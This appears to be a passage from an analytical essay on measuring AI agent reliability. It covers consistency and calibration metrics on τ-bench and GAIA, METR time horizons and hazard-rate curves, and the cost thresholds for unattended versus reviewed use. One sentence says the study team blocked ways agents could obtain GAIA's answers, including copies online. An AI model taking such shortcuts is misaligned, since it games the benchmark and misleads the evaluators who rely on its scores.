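The faulty scores have one use, because each equals the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In a March 2026 copy of the τ-bench results, the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, so the most consistent agent had mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks and the least consistent on 18.

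Agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. On GAIA, scores for the mix ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and scores for the order from 0.53 to 0.79. An agent might run a search, open a file and do a calculation on every attempt, but in a different order each time. This makes its work harder to audit, though the answer may be just as good. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, where some models took many more actions on hard questions.

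Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a model with more ways to solve a problem varies more between runs. That may be true, but there are also more tasks that small models fail on every run, and the formula counts those repeated failures as consistency.

Most agents scored close to 1 on **robustness** to faults and altered formats, but robustness to reworded requests varied more. Most of the leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench, while prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question can start the wrong search, and every later step builds on that mistake. In a τ-bench airline task, the short list of permitted actions limits how far an agent can go wrong.

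The fault test was mild. In the published procedure, a fault occurs on 20% of calls, and a failed call gets up to three chances to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting failure. A score near 1 shows that agents can handle an occasional outage, but not that they would cope with a service that stays down for hours. The altered formats also didn't include a full database migration or a new version of a tool.

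**Predictability** improved mainly in calibration. Early models were badly overconfident, while newer ones, especially Claude models, give confidence ratings much closer to their real success rates. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA but had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57. Its Brier score was 0.80, worse than the score of about 0.84 it would have received by giving 79% confidence for every answer.

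This matters to anyone who wants an agent to hand its doubtful cases to a person. Knowing that an agent is wrong a fifth of the time doesn't help much if its confidence ratings don't show which cases are likely to be wrong. The study used only the agents' own ratings, which any customer can ask for. A separate model that checks the transcript might do better, at extra cost.

**Safety** improved noticeably. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent broke no rules on 67% of tasks, compared with 99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common remaining violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. The profile score excludes safety, which is reasonable for a buyer worried about rare disasters, but this leaves out one of the clearest improvements and makes the overall trend flatter. The compliance scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong.

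Uneven progress of this kind isn't peculiar to agents. Stanford researchers tested more than 500 image-recognition models on identifying animals, tumours and land use, in a project funded by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They scored each model in five ways:

- its accuracy on images like those in its training data
- its accuracy on slightly different images
- its ability to spot unfamiliar images
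- its calibration
- its resistance to deliberate tampering

Almost every change to training improved only one of these measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models better on slightly different images but had no clear effect on calibration.

The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of other data and is then adapted to its task. It raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. CSET's finding partly supports both sides of the argument about forecasting. Improvement on one measure is poor evidence of improvement on the others, yet general pre-training, which also makes language models more capable, improved several at once. Image classifiers don't plan or use tools, so neither result applies directly to agents.

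### How a better model can get a lower score

Outcome consistency is a poor measure for a two-year trend, which compares agents of very different accuracy. A task that an agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always solves, while a task it solves half the time scores 0. Suppose an old agent always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six. A new agent always solves those four and two more, and solves the rest half the time. The new agent has lower outcome consistency, even though it solves every task at least as often as the old one.

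| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Breadth | 40% | 100% |
| Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) | 40% | 60.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Outcome consistency fell by 0.4 even though the new model did better on six tasks and worse on none. The score fell because the new model sometimes succeeded on tasks that the old model always failed.

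Average reliability on the tasks within reach also falls, from 100% to 80%, because the average now includes four tasks that succeed only half the time, so the problem isn't limited to the Princeton formula. Following the same tasks from one model to the next avoids it. Four tasks stay at 100%, two rise from 0 to 100%, and four rise from 0 to 50%.

The effect appears in real scores. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had 79.2% accuracy. Another agent got 25.7% of the questions right and had the same overall profile score, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 76.2% right, though few buyers would consider those two equally dependable.

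Some of this follows from the mathematics. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for an agent that succeeds 12.9% of the time, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. A model that improves from very poor to good therefore passes through a middle range where its consistency can be much lower. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues noticed that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed them every time.

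A broken test can produce a high consistency score. While checking its software, the team found that a missing component had made agents fail every GAIA task with a spreadsheet attached. Because the agents failed every time, each of those tasks would have received a perfect score for outcome consistency. The team fixed this for the final version. It also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies online.

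Most of the other metrics give no credit for failing every time:

- **Pass^k** rises in the ten-task example, because a task that always fails contributes 0.
- **The robustness ratios** ignore a task that always fails, since it adds nothing to accuracy in either condition. They can still drop if a new model solves extra tasks only in their original wording.
- **Calibration and the Brier score** reward an agent for a failed task only if it gave a low confidence rating, and discrimination only if it rated its successes higher.
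- **Resource consistency** uses only successful runs, so a task that always fails drops out.

The two action metrics don't depend on success, so an agent that gives up in the same way every time scores well on them. The Brier score, by contrast, can rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will get right. An agent that can't tell these tasks apart and states its true average success rate for every one scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. Part of the improvement in predictability could therefore come from accuracy alone.

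The ten-task effect could account for some of the slow overall trend, but it is too small to hide a large improvement. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, which makes up a third of the profile score, so a loss of 0.4 in outcome consistency lowers the profile score by about 0.04. That is as big as the whole gain between the two Gemini Pro models on GAIA.

In that pair, however, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while the order-of-actions score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and held the total down. That drop is a reason for concern if the owner needs to audit every step, but not if they only want the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking different routes to a result can be an advantage, and they suggest leaving out the action metrics in those cases.

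A difference in settings may also make the newer models look less reliable. The team set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero where it could. This wasn't possible for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they ran on their default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models and most of the older ones aren't, so this source of variation was switched off for the older models but probably not for many of the newer ones. Even so, the team found reasoning models generally more reliable than the others.

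These problems weaken the claim that two years of progress in accuracy brought almost no progress in reliability. Three other findings don't depend on giving credit for failure, so the evidence for them remains: agents still get mixed results on tasks they can do, rewording a question can change the result, and a very accurate agent can be bad at spotting its own errors.

### The authors' replies and doubts

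Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need a separate reliability profile unless they are perfectly accurate, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as Systems A and B do. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. But they expect agents to stay well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks because researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

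This answer is good for someone choosing between two agents with equal accuracy, but it is less helpful for interpreting a trend, because accuracy changes from model to model. Harder benchmarks don't solve this problem either. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs it to do that job dependably, and the job doesn't get harder when a new benchmark has harder tasks.

They also answer the complaint that consistency isn't always desirable. People use a brainstorming tool to get varied ideas, so the same list every time would be useless. They advise weighting the metrics according to the job, which is sensible, but it means the single profile score has little meaning for any particular buyer.

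In a post about the draft study, Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why their broader view could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. To keep their expectation of slow progress from shaping the list of metrics, they borrowed the dimensions from established engineering fields and fixed the list before running the experiments. This protects against picking metrics to fit the results, but a metric can still be flawed, as the error in outcome consistency showed.

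Accuracy might also rise to three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), where they think it would no longer matter how agents fail, but they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

The study's two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The team also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps, and didn't test commercial ones such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Companies deploy the scaffold and model together, and a better scaffold might make agents more reliable by checking its own work or recovering from mistakes. But testing at zero temperature may make some agents look steadier than they would be in use, because developers sometimes need a higher setting to get the best accuracy.

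They are still unsure how fast reliability is improving, since it could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In their draft, they extended the trend as a straight line, and agents reached a perfect score in only three years. They reject this projection because they expect something more like Karpathy's march of nines.

The two assumptions lead to very different dates. Suppose the profile score is now 0.85, about where the leading agents are, and is rising by 0.05 a year. On a straight line it reaches 1 after three years. If instead the remaining shortfall shrinks by a constant proportion, starting at the same pace, the shortfall after t years is

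0.15 × e^(−t/3)

On the curve, the score reaches 0.945 after three years and 0.985, a tenfold cut in the shortfall from 1, after almost seven. After one year, the straight line gives 0.90 and the curve about 0.89. The two benchmarks have only 26 and 165 tasks, so next year's results are unlikely to show which projection is right.

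## Whether reliability is only breadth with a delay

METR's time horizons allow a better test of this than the two small Princeton benchmarks. METR has run dozens of models on large suites of tasks, mostly in software, and reports a 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon for each. If reliability is only breadth with a delay, the 80% horizon should trail the 50% horizon by a steady amount, and so should the horizons at 90% and 99%.

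### Two horizons from one curve

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals who are new to the task to finish it as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each task usually gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

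Each model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR fits a and b to each model's results. At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the right-hand side is zero. At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

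GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. These two horizons imply that b is about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 should succeed about 36% of the time.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not by how long the agent works. When the agent succeeds, it usually takes several times less time than a human.

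The best model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

To keep up with AI models, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the larger suite. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

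Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. At these ratios, a 50% horizon of 27 hours gives an 80% horizon of five to seven hours.

### The case for a single trend

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The margin of error was about 40 days, so the two trends were effectively the same. This is why METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

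METR's argument is easiest to see on a graph with task length on a logarithmic scale. Each model's success curve starts near 100% for short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones. If a new model doubles the horizon at every success rate, its curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. The 99% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, but it reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does.

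Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models. They compared METR's standard method, which gives each model its own slope b, with a version in which all models share one slope and differ only in position. They measured how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The shared slope did better on eleven of twelve measures, confirming an earlier result by Alexander Barry for METR. If newer models' curves were much steeper or shallower than older models' curves, separate slopes should have predicted better.

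This is the best evidence that only the position of the curve has changed, but it has two limits. METR has to estimate each separate slope from one model's results, so noise could hide a slow change in shape. Also, none of the twelve measures focuses on the 99% threshold. Six are specific to the 50% and 80% thresholds, and the other six score predictions across the whole curve.

The growth rate is also fairly robust to uncertainty in the human times, so forecasters know it better than they know the current horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, and taking them into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would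 raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### How small failures add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it finishes the whole task 82% of the time (0.99^20). With 100 steps, it finishes 37% of the time. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

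Ord turned this into a rule for converting one horizon into another. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is a constant λ. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then e^(−λt). Setting that equal to p gives a horizon of T(p) = −ln p / λ, and dividing by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. Ord also used these ratios to calculate that each extra nine delays reaching a given horizon by about two years at the growth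 rate of the time.

The rule fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, using one number per model instead of two. Ord thought this suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

People didn't fit the rule. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of tasks that take 12 hours, eight times as long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, because it halves the success rate for each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

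In February 2026, Ord added that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had changed his view, and that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that mostly fail early. It adds a shape parameter k:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the scale. With k = 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. With k below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1, it rises. Solving for t as before gives

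T(p) = T(50%) × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, as Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The human value predicts 22% success at 12 hours, consistent with what Ord saw. Larger models had a much lower overall hazard rate than smaller ones, but k showed no clear relation to size. That supports METR's view, because it means progress moved the curve without changing its shape.

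The shape of the curve still greatly affects the horizons at high success rates. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours and applies three values of k. The last column uses a logistic curve like METR's, with the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve for k = 0.6.

| Required success rate | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
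| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |

When k falls from 1 to 0.6, the 80% horizon roughly halves and the 99% horizon shrinks to about a seventeenth. An agent that completes three-day office tasks half the time might be 99% reliable on 23-minute tasks if k is 1, but only on tasks of a minute and a half if k is 0.6.

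METR's data don't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven of the 14 models better, and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared Ord's exponential curve with METR's on a set of mathematical puzzles, and the two gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

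The curves agree where most of the data are and diverge near 100%. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull horizon was ten to a hundred times shorter than the logistic one at the highest success rates. The gap in the table is smaller, about twofold at 99% and fourfold at 99.9%, because those two curves pass through the same 50% and 80% points. The gap therefore depends partly on how the analyst fits the curves, which is another reason not to take any 99% horizon literally.

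The choice of curve also affects what a longer horizon implies about the agent. Ord argues that if every horizon doubles, the hazard rate must have halved, but this is exact only when the hazard rate is constant. With k = 0.6, cutting the hazard rate by about a third is enough to double every horizon.

### Different tasks or different runs

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, like System A, or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the answer is "somewhere in between". On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

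If GPT-5 averaged 50% on the third of tasks with mixed results, its breadth across all the tasks was 67% and its average reliability on the tasks it could do was 75%. Multiplying the two gives the horizon's 50% success rate. More of the shortfall came from tasks it couldn't do than from tasks it did unreliably. But six runs are too few to establish high reliability.

The pattern holds across models. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If success had depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% would have been unanimous. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and a given model tends to fail on the same ones each time.

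*Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises time horizons for not separating consistent agents from erratic ones, but METR's repeated runs contain the missing information.

These differences between tasks also offer another explanation for Hamilton's falling hazard rate. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its 50% horizon is 100 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its hazard rate is constant within each kind.

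The agent's average success rate is 75% at one hour and 47% at ten hours, by which point it fails nearly all the hard tasks. At 20 hours, the average is still 44%. The agent's chance of failing in the next minute never changed on any task, but someone who saw only these averages would conclude that it became steadier as it worked.

Ord mentioned this possibility in his original essay, and Zhao proved a general version. METR can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task, however accurately it measures a Weibull or logistic curve. Hamilton's k may therefore describe how much tasks of the same length differ, which has more to do with breadth than with how an agent behaves as it works.

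Repeated runs can help separate the two. Call the shape of the hazard within a single task w, so that w = 1 means a constant hazard rate. In Zhao's model, where tasks have different difficulties but hazards of the same shape, an agent's chance of succeeding r times in a row on tasks of length t is

pass^r at length t = success on one run at length r^(1/w) × t

With w = 1, four successes in a row on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on a four-hour task, so the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, averaged over models. In Zhao's model, that makes w about 1.6. The hazard rate would then rise during a task, which is the opposite of what Hamilton's curve suggests.

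This is fairly good news for forecasters. An agent that needs to succeed four times in a row loses a little more than one doubling of its horizon, compared with two doublings under a constant hazard rate. The result isn't evidence about 99% reliability, because an agent that passes all four runs half the time could still have many tasks on which it fails one run in ten.

Zhao's own analysis of METR's data is more cautious. None of the main tests gave evidence of a hazard rate that falls over the course of a task. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches in METR's older data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the results pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao limited the newer data to tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models gave a clear result.

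### When a longer task makes the same step harder

Even a clear result would depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Compounding calculations rest on a similar assumption when they use the same success rate per step for tasks of every length. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has a single length and METR records only whether the agent finished it.

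Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, with identical numbers, so any difference on the first 24 steps had to come from the task being longer.

In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments with new sets of numbers found the same effect, including one on a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

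In one of these experiments, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued. For this model, most of the increase came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (word fragments). When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level for short tasks.

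The usual compounding calculation is therefore too optimistic for these models. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step of a short task may be less reliable on the same steps of a long one, so its chance of completing 100 steps without error would be below 37%. The result also suggests splitting long work into short pieces and checking the result of each before passing it on. The models were small and did arithmetic, and Zhao leaves open whether the same effect occurs in long software tasks.

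### Arguments about the 80% horizon

Jonas Moss distinguishes a "typical" 80% horizon, which is for tasks of ordinary difficulty for their length, from a "marginal" one, which averages over all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones. Suppose one-hour tasks are split equally into easy, ordinary and hard ones, and an agent succeeds on 100% of the easy ones, 95% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the hard ones. One hour is well within the agent's typical 80% horizon because it succeeds on 95% of ordinary tasks. Its average success rate across all three groups is only 78%, so one hour is just beyond its marginal horizon.

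In Moss's analysis, as Zhao summarises it, the marginal and typical 80% horizons differ by about a factor of ten. Someone who sends an agent every task that comes in needs the marginal horizon, while the typical horizon is more useful to someone who can recognise the hard tasks and withhold them. Both figures can be correct for the same agent, so anyone who uses an 80% horizon in a forecast should specify which one they mean.

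A second argument is about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons based on METR's data with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, he puts the METR-based 80% horizon at 33 times the one at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. He also compares an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 with company figures that work out to about 12 and 9 minutes.

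The METR-based estimates are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's own figure for November is up to 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests between four and nine hours at 80%. Even that is at least 20 times longer than the company figures. Some gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

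Naam's critics also raised the problem of tasks that no agent could complete. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If a tenth of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to average 80%. With k = 0.6, the impossible tasks would cut its 50% horizon by about a quarter and its 80% horizon by about two-thirds. If more than a fifth are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

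A short 80% horizon can thus come from missing breadth as well as poor reliability. Repeated runs would help tell them apart, because an agent fails every time at a task it cannot do.

Another approach is to replace the fixed percentage with the longest task length at which an agent is at least as reliable as a skilled person. This is closer to the choice an employer faces, since people also fail. But the result depends heavily on the shape of both curves. With Ord's figure of an hour and a half for people's 50% horizon and Hamilton's values of k, GPT-5 matches people on tasks of up to between three and five hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon is more reliable than people at every length METR has tested.

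By this measure, the horizon rises from a few hours to no visible limit in little more than a year, although the agents' reliability did not change dramatically. The human side of the comparison is also weak, because METR's professionals were new to each task, and someone who does the same work every week would presumably fail less often.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR says that at 99%, its results would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. Its suite has only 228 tasks, so if three of them had faulty scoring that no agent could pass, an agent that never made a mistake would still average 98.7%. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing curves at failure rates of around one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 tasks.

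The short tasks that a 99% horizon depends on cause another problem. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI agent, a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

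The calculated 99% horizons for a 27-hour model run from 1.4 to 23 minutes, so most of that range falls in this flat region. There, a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot, and a few unusual tasks could decide whether METR reported 3 minutes or 20. Measuring how often agents fail at one kind of short task that people want done would be more informative.

### What a separate trend would look like

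METR's view has held up well between 50% and 80% reliability. Reliability would need its own forecast only if the success curve changed shape as well as position.

Such a change could be small at 80% and large at 99%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which corresponds to a k of about 0.83, and 0.18 for GPT-5, which corresponds to about 0.67. A difference of this size between two models could easily be noise. If it were real, and both models had the same 50% horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon would be more than three times as long as GPT-5's.

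If developers raised a model's k from 0.6 to 0.9 while its 50% horizon stayed at 27 hours, its 99% horizon would grow from 1.4 to 15 minutes. Under METR's single trend, the same gain would take more than three doublings, or about a year at the current pace.

Reliability could also stop improving while horizons keep growing. Suppose an agent makes a random mistake on 2% of tasks, however short they are, perhaps because it misreads the request. With k = 0.6, this lowers the 50% horizon by about 5% and the 80% horizon by about 15%, both well within METR's uncertainty. But the agent can't reach 99% reliability on tasks of any length, however much its 50% and 80% horizons grow. METR's extrapolation from 80% assumes that agents have no such minimum error rate, and its published horizons can't show whether they do.

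Repeated runs could reveal a change in consistency even if the single-run curve stays the same. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in how often they succeed twice in a row, just as Systems A and B do despite their equal scores. In Zhao's results, repeated runs of models with longer horizons tended to agree more than the single-run curve alone would predict. That could mean that newer models are becoming more consistent in a way the horizons don't measure. Zhao doesn't draw this conclusion, because the tasks fall on a different part of the curve for a stronger model, and that alone might produce the pattern. Testing whether newer models are more consistent would require new tasks near each model's own horizon, with enough runs of each task to distinguish a 90% success rate from 99%.

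## How much reliability a use requires, and how narrowing the task supplies it

Whether the difference between 90% and 99% matters to an owner depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Each correct payment is worth V to the company, and each mistake costs it L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average invoice is worth pV − (1 − p)L. When the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero, unattended use pays if

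p > L / (V + L)

If a success earns $20 (V) and a mistake costs $50 to fix (L), the required reliability is 71%. If a mistake permanently loses $20,000 by sending it to the wrong account, the required reliability is 99.9%. In nines, the requirement is log₁₀(1 + L/V), or about half a nine for the $50 mistake and three nines for the $20,000 one. Once a failure costs much more than a success earns, each tenfold increase in the cost of failure adds about one nine.

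L is an average, so rare but expensive mistakes can raise it a lot. If 399 mistakes in 400 cost $50 and the other one costs $20,000, the average is about $100, and the required reliability rises from 71% to 83%. An owner who has seen only a few dozen mistakes has probably never seen the expensive kind and will set the requirement too low.

### Clerks and reviewers

Companies have to pay their invoices somehow, so doing nothing is rarely the real alternative. Say a clerk now does the work with success rate q and costs w more per invoice than the agent. The agent is the better choice if

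p > q − w / (V + L)

The saving on wages lets the agent be somewhat less reliable than the clerk, but the allowable gap shrinks as mistakes get more expensive. If the agent saves $10 an invoice, its reliability can be 14 percentage points lower than the clerk's when a mistake costs $50, but only 0.05 points lower when a mistake costs $20,000.

The company can also keep the agent and have someone review each payment before it goes out. If a review costs R and the reviewer stops every mistake, the average invoice is worth pV − R, so supervised use pays if p > R/V. L doesn't matter because no mistake gets through. At $4 a review, an agent that is right slightly more than one time in five is worth using, even if an unnoticed mistake would cost $20,000.

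The option of review also raises the success rate that unattended use requires. Dropping the reviewer saves R on every invoice and costs L on every mistake, so it saves money overall only if the agent's success rate p is greater than 1 − R/L. The table gives the success rate at which unattended use starts to beat each alternative, assuming a clerk who is right 99.99% of the time.

| Alternative to unattended use | Mistakes cost $50 | Mistakes cost $20,000 |
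|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 71% | 99.9% |
| Pay a clerk $10 more per invoice | 86% | 99.94% |
| Review every payment for $4 | 92% | 99.98% |

If a mistake costs $50, the company should start using the agent with a reviewer once it is 20% reliable and drop the reviewer at 92%. If a review costs only $1, the thresholds for dropping the reviewer, shown in the last row, rise to 98% and 99.995%. Better review tools should therefore lead companies to adopt supervised agents sooner but wait longer before letting them work unattended.

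Real reviewers miss some mistakes. If they miss a share m, supervised use pays when p > (R + mL) / (V + mL). When mistakes cost $50, a reviewer who misses one in 20 raises the minimum p from 20% to 29%. When mistakes cost $20,000, the same reviewer raises it to 98.4%, and even one who misses only one in 1,000 raises it to 60%. Supervised use therefore needs either a reliable agent or an extremely careful reviewer when failures are most expensive.

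Reviewing an AI's work can take nearly as long as doing the work without it. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a trial with 296 patients, radiologists who started from an AI draft improved their reports but saved only 18.3% of their reading time. A radiologist still has to look at the whole image to know whether the draft is right. In work like this, most of the possible time savings come from cases that nobody reviews.

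### Limits that regulators set

An owner who uses the formula counts their own losses, but some failures can also kill passengers or neighbours. For these, regulators usually set the limit themselves and tie it to the severity of the harm. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people on board, the limit is about once in ten million flight hours.

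Industrial safety engineers use a similar scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. A device that acts only in an emergency, such as a shut-off valve, may fail up to one time in ten at the lowest level and one time in 10,000 at the highest. This 99.99% reliability can be enough because emergencies are rare. If such a valve is needed once in ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 100,000 years.

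These limits apply to a whole system over a period of use, so they don't translate directly into a success rate per task. An AI system that made 1,000 decisions an hour, each capable of destroying the aircraft, would need twelve nines of reliability per decision to meet the airliner limit. Aircraft designers reach such figures with backups. If two controls each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Two copies of one language model reading the same misleading document would probably make the same mistake, so the second copy would add much less reliability.

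Another common rule is to match human performance. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose that any unattended system in British hospitals should at least meet the professional standard for people who report chest X-rays. The rule allows for the fact that people make mistakes too, and it is easier to defend to the public than a calculation of costs.

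Two readers with the same error rate do equal harm only if their errors are equally serious. In a Danish study, a radiologist graded missed findings on chest X-rays without knowing whether a person or an AI tool had missed them. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the AI's misses were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists know why the patient came in and the software doesn't have that information. If an AI tool's average mistake does twice as much harm as a radiologist's, the tool can make at most half as many mistakes without leaving patients worse off.

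### Limiting the operating domain

If a system is not reliable enough for a use, its owner can wait for a better one or narrow its task now. The simplest way to narrow the task is to limit the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system may act. This helps when failures are concentrated in cases that someone can recognise beforehand.

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. Regular suppliers sent 800 of the invoices in a standard format, and the agent fails on 8 of those. The other 200 are handwritten, disputed or in an unfamiliar currency, and it fails on 92. If the company gives the agent only the invoices from regular suppliers, the same model's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, but it handles a fifth fewer invoices. Waymo similarly limits its driverless cars by area and type of road.

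The boundary of an operating domain has to depend on something known before the work starts, such as the supplier's name, a patient's age or the city. "Easy invoices" is not an operating domain, because someone would have to read the invoice to find out whether it was easy.

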